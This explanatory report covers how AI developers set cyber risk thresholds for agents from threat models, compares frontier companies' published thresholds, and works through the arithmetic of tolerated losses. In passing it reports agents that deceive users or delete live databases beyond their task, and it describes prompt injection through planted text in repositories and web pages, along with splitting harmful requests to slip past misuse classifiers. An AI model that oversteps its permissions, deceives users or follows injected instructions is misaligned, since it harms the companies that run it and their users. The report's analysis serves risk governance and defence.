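# Setting risk thresholds for AI agents from threat models, and matching mitigations to them

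## What a threshold is and how it connects a threat model to a mitigation

In AI safety, a threshold is a limit that a developer, regulator or user of AI sets in advance, along with the actions required once a system reaches it. Developers of the most capable models publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, policies that also describe how they test for severe risks and what precautions they take. The idea comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, whose regulators have for decades set a maximum acceptable probability of a fatal accident. AI developers mostly base their thresholds on capabilities instead, stating what a model must be able to do before it counts as dangerous. Much of the debate about thresholds is over whether capabilities are a good enough substitute for the probability of harm. The disagreement is greater for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal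 over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code shell or a company's software.

### One agent, from threat model to publication

Some coding agents can run commands and reach the internet. A programmer might ask one to fix a bug in a company's software. The agent would then read the code, look up the error message online, edit files, run the tests and try again, perhaps for an hour, before anyone checked its work. An attacker could use the same abilities to break into another company's network.

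The developer of the model behind this agent has to decide whether to release it, and with what precautions. That decision starts from a threat model, a structured account of how harm could come about that specifies an actor, the actor's access, the steps from access to harm, a target, and a loss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives a simple example. Moderately resourced criminals attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. AI helps them harvest email addresses, write the malware and compose convincing phishing messages. Each step now takes less skill and time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and the firms lose more money. Breaking the threat down this way gives the developer something to measure at every step.

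Ziosi and colleagues also point out that "threat modelling" has two meanings. In cybersecurity it means asking who could attack a system, while in AI safety it often means asking what harm the system could do to others. A coding agent needs both kinds of threat model. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) sets out a cybersecurity threat model. In it, the agent follows its instructions but makes mistakes, the machines around it work as designed, and the attacker cannot alter the agent but can write text that the agent will read. The attacker uses prompt injection, which means placing text in a web page or code repository that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions.

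| Part | Attack with the agent | Attack through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A moderately resourced criminal group | An outsider who cannot alter the agent |
| Access | An account with the developer | Text in a repository or web page that the agent reads |
| Steps | Harvest addresses, write malware, send phishing messages, lock the victim's files | Plant instructions, wait for the agent to read them, let it act with its own permissions |
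| Target | Small and medium-sized firms | The company that runs the agent |
| Loss | Ransom payments, stolen data | Leaked passwords, deleted data |

An attack through the agent requires an agent with more authority than its task needs, but not an especially clever model, so tools and permissions belong in the threat model. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, separates an agent's autonomy from its action space, the set of actions that its tools allow. Autonomy depends largely on configuration. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can let it carry out many steps from a single prompt, and one of its modes is called "dangerously-skip-permissions". Stein argues that the underlying model determines whether an agent tends to misbehave, while the tools determine whether that tendency does any damage. An agent with tools only for reasoning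 can deceive its user but cannot delete a live database, as agents in commercial use have done.

The same model can be low-risk in one deployment and high-risk in another. If the coding agent has only a copy of the code, no internet access and a person who approves each command, an injected instruction can do very little damage. If it has the password to the live database, an open browser and a night of unsupervised work, a single bad step can cause a loss that nobody is there to stop, and every further hour adds more such steps. Deployments seem to be moving in the riskier direction. Stein examined 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to software. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein measured usage by downloads, and only a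 minority of the tools had download figures, so the trend is a proxy for what agents actually do.

The developer can use the threat model to write a threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), reproduces one that Amazon published in 2025. A model crosses this threshold if it gives a moderately skilled attacker "material uplift", beyond what other public research or tools offer, in discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. The threshold matches a threat model quite closely, with an actor, two of the steps and a baseline.

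*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes how threat modelling helps to set thresholds and how evaluations of dangerous capabilities then measure how close a model has come to them. For the coding agent, evaluators might test whether it can find and exploit flaws in a practice network. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. "Material uplift" probably fails that standard, since two careful evaluators could disagree about what is material, even given identical test results.

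The trigger is the evidence or event that puts a mitigation into force, and it need not prove that the model has crossed the threshold. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Acting without proof is sensible for this kind of test, because a model that fails to break into the practice network may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor prompts and tools.

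A mitigation is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, and the right one depends on the threat model. Limiting the agent's permissions is the obvious first step against attacks through the agent. Ziosi and colleagues describe the order of preference that safety engineers follow: change the design first, then add guards, and rely on instructions to the user last, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. For the coding agent, this means it is better to remove internet access where the task does not need it than to monitor the traffic, and better to monitor the traffic than to put a warning in the manual. These measures do little against a ransomware group that connects the model to its own tools. In that case, the developer has to act on the model and on access to it, by training it to refuse, watching accounts for signs of misuse, or reserving its strongest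 cyber abilities for vetted users.

The developer then checks the remaining risk, often by having testers attack the safeguards, and may write a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. If too much risk remains, the developer adds measures and repeats the check, or holds the model back. The last step is to publish the threshold and the results compared with it, so that outsiders can ask whether the developer's decision followed from them.

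### Four kinds of threshold

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, distinguishes four kinds of threshold by what they measure.

A compute threshold is set on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk when their training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. Developers can forecast this number before training starts and have little room to dispute it afterwards. But it is a weak guide to danger, because better algorithms let developers build risky models with less compute, and some large models have only harmless abilities. It also doesn't account for tools, since the coding agent has the same training compute with or without a shell. The Forum recommends using compute thresholds at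 most as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

Amazon's cyber threshold is a capability threshold, which means it is defined by something a model can do. Developers can test for it today, and it is more closely tied to harm than a compute threshold is. But it leaves out everything about the world the model is released into. Jackson and colleagues also criticize how companies have written such thresholds. Many use qualifiers like "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them, and they draw a yes-or-no line where the evidence supports only probabilities. They also often don't specify whether the test covers the model alone or the model in the hands of a skilled attacker with good tools. For an agent, that difference could change whether it crosses the threshold.

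A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent for AI might limit how much a model may increase the chance, in percentage points, that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Risk thresholds apply to the harm itself, which is what people care about, and they can put cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale. But the risk from frontier AI is hard to estimate, because there is little of the accident data and understanding of failures that aviation regulators rely on.

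Meta's 2025 framework uses an outcome-based threshold. Such a threshold specifies a harmful outcome and the threat scenarios that would produce it, and a model reaches it by enabling one of those scenarios. One of Meta's outcomes is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice. Meta pairs it with an enabling capability, which is solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. Threat scenarios remain useful after any particular benchmark is outdated, and they keep the focus on harm when the underlying skill also has legitimate uses. However, Meta's test is whether the model would "uniquely" enable the scenario, so a model that only matches what attackers can already get elsewhere may not reach the threshold. Jackson and colleagues also object that break-ins at fully patched networks are rare, so a developer who focuses on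 them can miss smaller gains to ordinary attackers that add up to more damage.

### Whether estimates of risk should decide

Capability thresholds have become the usual choice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found them in nine of twelve published policies in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that risk thresholds are more principled but capability thresholds are easier to use, and that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

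To set a capability threshold, a company first defines how much risk it will accept, such as a maximum rise in the yearly chance that criminals use its coding agent to cause a certain sum in damage. It then builds a risk model, which traces how attackers would use the agent's abilities and what losses would follow. Finally, it estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the threshold, and before a release the company mainly has to test whether the agent has reached it. US nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide which general requirements to place on power plants.

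Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to set a risk threshold even when a capability threshold makes the decision, and two seem strongest. First, capability thresholds written without a risk threshold can unintentionally allow very different levels of danger, for example by being strict for cyberattacks and lax for persuasion. Second, a company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, and setting the limit before estimating the risk leaves less room for that incentive to affect the decision.

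Koessler and colleagues also give reasons not to rely on risk thresholds. There is little data from past incidents, experts don't understand well why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know the attackers. Foundation models, like electricity, have more uses than anyone can foresee, so a regulator would have to specify which consequences count. Someone would also have to decide how much a life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty. A strict limit also gives assessors a reason to estimate low. To make that harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors judge the stages of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, and that none of them produce the final figure. In 2024 they concluded that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve.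 Later attempts to calculate a threshold from a model of attacks test whether estimates have improved enough.

Critics of capability thresholds say that capability is a poor proxy for risk. Jackson and colleagues write that the same capability may be manageable in one context and intolerable in another, depending on the mitigations available and on what attackers are doing. Ziosi and colleagues add that a capability threshold captures the possibility of harm but not its likelihood, so a developer has trouble showing that the mitigation it triggers is proportionate to the risk.

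Koessler and colleagues concede that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, since it leaves out how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. They answer that evaluators can measure capabilities with much less uncertainty than risk, and that the company accounts for the missing factors when it uses the risk model to set the threshold. They would also estimate risk directly as a second check, in case a capability threshold is set at the wrong level or becomes outdated.

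This is a good answer, though it still relies largely on a weak estimate. A capability threshold based on a bad risk model is a bad threshold, but the company benefits from making the doubtful estimate before a particular launch depends on the result. For agents, the risk model also has to assume a set of tools and permissions, and customers can grant wider ones the day after release. The calibration then no longer fits the agent in use, even though the AI model has not changed.

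### Inherent, residual and marginal risk

The word "risk" in these arguments can refer to three quantities. Inherent risk is the risk before any mitigation, when the coding agent has all its tools and no refusals or monitoring. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the system and the risk in a chosen baseline, such as a world where attackers have only today's tools.

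Measuring marginal risk makes sense for harms that existed before AI. Criminals attacked networks long before coding agents, so it would be odd to hold a developer responsible for all such attacks. Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk in such cases, provided the increase is measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers have variously used human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

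The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer permits each new model to add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a severe cyberattack, and measures every model against its predecessor. After five releases the chance has risen by five points, yet no model has crossed the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. If developers use rivals' models as the baseline, the same drift occurs across the industry, and Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A fixed baseline avoids the drift, but the developer has to keep defending a comparison with conditions that no longer hold.

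### What proportional mitigation requires

A proportional mitigation is one whose strength rises with the risk it addresses. The UK nuclear industry applies this principle with numerical limits. A risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule is called "as low as reasonably practicable". Critics find it vague, and some say it stifles innovation. Still, the UK approach meets both requirements of proportionality, because precautions grow with the danger and, above the upper limit, the expense of a remedy is no excuse for going ahead without it.

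AI frameworks include precautions that get stronger at each level. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, published four levels: basic safeguards; real-time monitoring and prompt filtering; phased release and access controls that involve several parties; and the maximum safeguards available. Conditions for halting are less common. In METR's comparison, all twelve policies include mitigations for deployment, but nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Meta's conditions are among the plainest. The company does not release a model at the "high" level, and it stops development at the "critical" level if mitigation is impossible.

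Both schemes depend on residual risk, since a dangerous model under strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker one with none. The nuclear regulator has a numerical limit on how much risk may remain, but OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the company decides what is sufficient at the time. A ceiling on residual risk constrains a developer only if the developer has stated beforehand what would make the available safeguards inadequate.

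### The Seoul commitments

Published thresholds became standard among leading developers within about two years. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and a company first tried one that September. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By June 2024, Koessler and colleagues counted three companies with frontier safety policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

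The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to go ahead with a system only if they judged that residual risk would stay below them. If no mitigation could achieve that, they would not develop or deploy the system. The commitments are voluntary and let each company define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other factors. At the summit where the companies made these commitments, 27 countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

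The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, listed six signatories that still had none at the end of that year, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. Existing frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds like those used in aviation regulation. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who has the authority to decide.

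## How leading developers arrived at similar cyber thresholds

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all treat advanced cyberattacks as a severe risk and set similar thresholds for it. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains how a developer can derive such a threshold from a threat model. The report is based on discussions among the members' own experts, so it is better evidence of what these companies agree on than of whether they are right. The members had also written their thresholds before it appeared, and the Forum says only that several of them had made cyber threat modelling part of their risk management. The method is therefore partly a reconstruction of how they chose their thresholds, but it still shows why the same two recur.

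### From a severe outcome to a threshold

Threat modelling usually starts with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. The Forum suggests identifying these by studying past disasters like the NotPetya malware and the Morris worm, surveying experts, and bringing AI researchers together with security specialists. The developer then turns each outcome into a scenario that specifies the attacker, vulnerability, techniques and estimated damage.

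Suppose a small group of attackers with basic computing skills and little money leaves a town without running water for several days. They get into the water company's office network through a flaw in its remote-access software, move from there to the machines that control the pumps, and shut them down.

The next step is to divide the attack into stages, a sequence security specialists call a kill chain. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In the water scenario, the group finds out what software the company runs, builds a program that exploits the flaw, gets that program into the network and runs it. The group then installs software that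 keeps the connection open, directs it from outside, and stops the pumps. The Forum also recommends MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of tactics from real attacks. Zhang warns that such frameworks describe what attackers have already done, so they are less suited to predicting what people might do with an unreleased model.

Only a few of these stages hold the group back. The group can do much of the reconnaissance with a search engine. But if the water company has fixed all the known flaws in its software, the group needs a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, and finding one takes expertise. Getting from the office network to the pumps is also hard. The Forum calls such obstacles bottlenecks and advises developers to concentrate their safety work on them. A model that finds zero-days could make the attack feasible, while one that only speeds up the reconnaissance would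 barely improve the group's chances. Records of real incidents, such as the security firm Mandiant's M-Trends reports, help developers check whether a supposed bottleneck stops attackers in practice.

The developer also has to state its assumptions about the attackers' skills, tools, resources and aims, and about which vulnerabilities are in scope. These assumptions determine where the bottleneck is. An intelligence service, for example, may be able to find zero-days without AI but lack the staff to attack forty water companies in the same week, in which case its bottleneck is labour.

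Each bottleneck then needs a test. The Forum describes a bottleneck assessment as a test of whether a model performs a task significantly better than the other resources available. It lists five tasks to check: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, escalating privileges (gaining more control inside a system, for example by moving through a network), and attacking a hardened target autonomously. For the water scenario, testers could give the model to one group of novices and a search engine to another, and compare how many in each group produce a working exploit. They could also put an agent in a simulated copy of the company's network and see whether it reaches the pumps.

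The developer then keeps updating the threat model with new test results, security research and incident reports, because attackers find uses for AI that the original exercise missed.

The small group's scenario leads almost directly to Microsoft's "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it gives "meaningful uplift to a low-to-medium skilled actor's ability" to carry out highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by discovering new zero-day exploit chains. The intelligence service's scenario leads to a threshold more like OpenAI's "High". A model reaches that one if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets.

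Attackers are short of both skill and labour, and each of the two shared thresholds covers one of these shortages. A model crosses the non-expert uplift threshold if it would significantly help people with little security training carry out sophisticated attacks. An AI system crosses the autonomous attack threshold if it could carry out a whole attack without human intervention. The Forum worries about autonomy because human attackers have limited time and expertise, whereas an autonomous system could attack many targets at once without stopping, which might overwhelm the people defending them.

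### How similar the thresholds are

The table condenses the Forum's comparison, which includes only thresholds on which it sees consensus, and adds what has happened to each policy since.

| Member | Cyber threshold as of January 2026 | Attacker specified | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material uplift in discovering valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | Moderately skilled, with undergraduate-level understanding | Same policy in April 2026 |
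| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | None | New policy version, April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None | Same policy in April 2026 |
| Meta | Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network; automated exploitation of zero-days before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage from scaled fraud | None | New framework, April 2026 |
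| Microsoft | High: meaningful uplift in highly disruptive attacks. Critical: meaningful uplift in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new strategies against hardened targets | High: low to medium skill. Critical: low skill, or a well-resourced expert for the new strategies | Same policy in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | High: automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting relevant vulnerabilities. Critical: zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or new end-to-end attacks from a high-level goal | None | Same thresholds in use in September 2026; revision under way |

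The April dates come from Zhang, who surveyed the policies in force on 21 April 2026. By then, Anthropic had moved from version 2.2 of its policy, which METR compared in 2025, to version 3.1. The thresholds in OpenAI's row come from its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. The company was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it was still applying the Critical level and described it in much the same terms as before.

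The thresholds agree less than the Forum's summary suggests. The Forum says that frameworks mostly focus on lowering the barrier for low-skilled attackers, but in its own comparison only Amazon and Microsoft specify the attacker's skill, and Amazon's attacker is not a novice. Meta and OpenAI describe complete automated attacks. Amazon and Anthropic mention automation more loosely, Microsoft includes it only at its lower "Medium" level, and Google DeepMind omits it. The most common element is the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities, which every member except Google DeepMind includes. Google DeepMind's threshold is also unusual because its wording is close to that of a risk threshold without the number. It refers to "expected harm", which combines likelihood and severity, yet the Forum classes it as a capability threshold.

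The levels also differ in purpose. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open new ones. Microsoft's Critical level is partly an extension of its High level, since both cover uplift to low-skilled attackers. Two models that different companies rate "Critical" may therefore have quite different abilities.

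Crossing one of these thresholds does not by itself prevent a release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes an enabling capability threshold, which marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards, from an acceptable deployment threshold, which the model has to meet once the safeguards are in place. Most of the cyber thresholds in the table are enabling capability thresholds. The members have converged much more on which capabilities call for further safeguards than on how much risk may remain at release.

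### Meta's outcome-based thresholds

Most of the developers use threat scenarios to set capability thresholds, but Meta includes the scenario in the threshold itself. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026 version) covers only outcomes that meet four criteria. The outcome must have a plausible causal path that testers can simulate at least in part. The harm must be catastrophic, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools and without general-purpose AI.

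Meta based its thresholds on outcomes because they stay relevant longer than particular capabilities. But the Forum notes that comprehensive and realistic scenarios are difficult to define and evaluate, and Meta acknowledges that the path to a catastrophe involves many things besides the model. A model may fail in a simulation because the simulation left out something a real attacker would have had. Meta also withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios because publishing them could help attackers. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot judge whether a simulation was a fair test.

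Meta has changed its test of a model's contribution. The "uniquely enable" test was in its earlier policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*. There is a decent case for that test. If attackers can already get equally good help elsewhere, a company that withholds its model gives up the benefits and prevents little harm. The Forum took a similar view of safety frameworks in general in its 2025 report, saying they are most useful for risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

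But whether a model uniquely enables an attack depends on what else is available, so this test allows the same drift as any baseline that includes rivals' models. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, each can truthfully say that its model does not uniquely enable an attack.

Read literally, "uniquely" also excludes models that only make existing attacks cheaper. Criminals already break into companies, so a model that lets them do it at a tenth of the cost does not uniquely enable the break-ins, even though it could lead to many more of them.

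Meta dropped most of the test in April 2026, when *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a "significantly updated and more rigorous" framework. The main question is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. The cyber scenarios include attacks that cost significantly less, or take significantly less time, than would be feasible without frontier AI. The first scenario involves a network with security typical of its kind, whereas the earlier version specified best-practice security. This change largely answers Jackson and colleagues' objection that fully patched networks are rare.

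The baseline in Meta's threshold matters as much as the verb. In 2025 the Forum described Meta as comparing its models with existing tools "including other frontier models". The 2026 criteria compare an outcome with what is possible without general-purpose AI, so a rival's release should no longer make Meta's model look safer. This is an improvement, but "substantially" is about as vague as "significantly", and the new test leaves more to Meta's judgement than the old one, which was too narrow.

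Part of Meta's Critical level still uses the phrase "uniquely enable", for a deployment whose risk Meta cannot mitigate. Meta previously promised to stop development at that level if mitigation was impossible. Its new framework lets development continue only once Meta has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to its "moderate or lower" level. Under this rule, Meta would still have to stop if no safeguard worked, but Meta itself now judges whether one does.

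### What the wording leaves open

The Forum acknowledges that what counts as "significant" uplift is a matter of judgement, and a trial would not settle it. Suppose 2 in 100 novices can complete an attack with a search engine, and 6 in 100 can do it with the model. The success rate has tripled, or risen by four percentage points. That means about 400 more successes if ten thousand people attempt the attack, but probably none if only ten do. The Forum leaves open how to define uplift that accumulates across many novices compared with uplift that lets one attacker carry out a very large attack.

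The result also depends on what the novices in the comparison group are allowed to use. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and tools. Microsoft's baseline includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed baseline from 2023 to assess a model before mitigations. A new model might offer a large uplift over 2023 tools but hardly any over the best current open-weight model.

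It is also unclear which attackers the thresholds cover. Frameworks generally include little about advanced persistent threats, the Forum's term for highly skilled and well-resourced groups. These groups may gain less from AI because they already have the skills, but they may also be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception because it covers experts with ample resources. Zhang looked for descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies and found none for cyber in Anthropic's. OpenAI's policy mentions "professional hackers" but doesn't describe their abilities. Magic, a smaller developer, was much more precise in 2024, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and \$1 million of computing power.

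Details about the attacker affect the test itself. Suppose an agent breaks into a test system in 3% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. An attacker has a 14% chance of at least one success in five attempts ($1-0.97^{5}$) and a 95% chance in a hundred ($1-0.97^{100}$). Zhang argues that an evaluator can't choose which number to use without first deciding how much time and money the attacker has. Developers say they want realistic tests, which they can only design with a particular attacker in mind.

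The term "hardened" has the same problem. Companies describe the targets in their thresholds as patched, hardened or protected by state-of-the-art practices, and the Forum finds little agreement on what best practice is. Meta's earlier threshold at least included examples, which were full patching and multi-factor authentication (requiring more than a password to log in). OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical level to "hardened" ones, so the boundary between them depends partly on what "reasonably" means.

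The benefit to defenders is perhaps the hardest thing to account for in a threshold. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the person who fixes it. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix. The Forum says that firms must weigh such benefits, but it gives no method for doing so. Meta's old zero-day threshold took defenders into account by covering flaws that a model could exploit "before defenders can find and patch them". The new scenario drops that condition and refers to flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find.

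Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard against all of them. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term. If they are right, a developer should not assume that equal access to a model benefits both sides equally.

Developers deal with dual use mainly through mitigations. Some give vetted security workers access to stronger abilities than the public gets. The Forum warns that applicants can fake credentials, and that small organisations may be unable to meet strict vetting requirements and so lose tools they need. For everyone else, developers can use classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. An attacker can get around them by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several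 accounts. Developers can also use the threat model to judge requests, since one that addresses a known bottleneck in an attack deserves more suspicion than a general question about security.

### How much evidence is enough

The Forum recommends considering several kinds of evidence together when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a single test is unlikely to settle the question. Developers often run cyber tests before adding safeguards, to find the model's maximum ability; after adding them, to measure how much they reduce it; and again close to release, since later training may have made the model more capable.

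The most direct evidence about autonomous attacks comes from testing agents on hacking tasks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must break into an isolated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Success may be misleading if the solution was in the model's training data, and the exercise specifies exactly what to find, while real attackers often don't know what they are looking for. A cyber range is a larger simulated network in which the agent must carry out an attack in several stages. It is more realistic, but it may have no defenders, so success there does not show that the agent could beat a company whose security team is watching for attacks. Developers have no standard for the tools and prompts that testers provide in either exercise, so results are difficult to compare between companies.

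Measuring non-expert uplift calls for a different experiment, a controlled trial that compares people with and without the model. Such trials seem rare. Of the more than forty public documents on cyber evaluations that the Forum lists, only two, both from 2024, include an uplift study. The list is incomplete, and companies may run trials that they do not publish, but it suggests that developers mostly judge whether a model would help a novice by testing what the model can do alone. A capable model might help a novice less than its score implies if the novice cannot tell good advice from bad, or more if a person can step in where the agent gets stuck.

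The companies do not share a set of benchmarks either. The Forum lists nine benchmarks that its members cite, but none is cited by more than three members, and the only one listed for Microsoft is not listed for any other member. Three members cite SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes ordinary software bugs. That skill is somewhat relevant to finding vulnerabilities but very different from attacking a network. Benchmarks also stop being informative when models score so highly that the results can no longer show further progress.

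The Forum says it remains unclear which combination of evidence would establish that a model has crossed a threshold. It does not say how many of its five bottleneck tasks a model must pass, or whether a strong result on zero-days outweighs a weak one on moving through a network. Developers can act before they are certain, and several have. But a policy that doesn't set a standard of proof also lets a company wait for more evidence. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that OpenAI's policy "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it treats the level of assurance.

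## Calculating a threshold from a model of attacks

A developer that wants to replace a word like "significant" with a number can start from the loss it is willing to tolerate and work backwards to what a model may be able to do. The simplest method uses the expected annual loss, which is the average loss per year if conditions stayed the same for many years:

$$\text{expected annual loss} = \text{attempts} \times \text{probability of success} \times \text{loss per success}$$

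Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year to break into a certain kind of company, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs \$50 million. That makes four successful attacks and an expected loss of \$200 million a year. If a new coding agent raises the success rate to 5%, ten attacks succeed and the expected loss rises by \$300 million, to \$500 million.

Suppose the developer decided in advance to tolerate \$100 million of added loss. The total loss may then reach \$300 million, which means six successful attacks out of 200. The threshold is therefore a success rate of 3%, and this agent exceeds it. The developer can still release the agent if mitigations cut the added loss by two thirds, from \$300 million to \$100 million.

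Cheap agents may also let criminals attack more often. If attempts double to 400 and 5% succeed, there are twenty successful attacks and the expected loss is \$1 billion. The added loss is now \$800 million, and mitigations must remove 87.5% of it. The 3% threshold also no longer works, because with 400 attempts the \$300 million limit allows a success rate of only 1.5%, which is lower than criminals managed without the agent. An agent could therefore break the limit by lowering the cost of attacks, even if each attack were no more likely to succeed. A developer that tested only how well the agent hacks would miss this risk.

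The same arithmetic works for accidents, such as a company's own agent paying out refunds it shouldn't.

A few developers have put numbers in their thresholds, but Jackson and colleagues show that the numbers cover only parts of the formula. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, which mostly affects the number of attempts. OpenAI later dropped that figure, for reasons that aren't known. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in the cost for an expert to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one with more than 100 deaths or \$1 billion in damage, which covers the loss per event but not its likelihood.

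### From a tolerated loss to a test

Testing directly whether an agent raises criminals' success rate from 2% to 3% would require real crimes, so the developer has to break the attack into steps that testers can reproduce. If the attack needs every step to work, its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, each estimated assuming the earlier steps worked.

To continue the invented example, suppose attackers get into the network 50% of the time, run their malware undetected 40% of the time, gain administrator rights 25% of the time and lock the backups along with the live data 40% of the time. Then

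$$0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.02$$

An agent that raises the third step's chance of success from 25% to 62.5% raises the whole attack's chance of success to 5%. To keep the whole attack at or below 3%, the third step must stay at or below 37.5%. This limit is the capability threshold that follows from the tolerated loss, and testers can check an agent against it on a practice network.

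However, an agent could do almost as much damage without a breakthrough at any step. If it raised the success rate of each of the four steps by a quarter of its original value, the whole attack would succeed 4.9% of the time. A developer that tested only the hardest step would see a modest improvement and might miss that the attack's overall success rate had more than doubled. Bottlenecks are a good place to start testing, but the threshold has to apply to the product of all four success rates.

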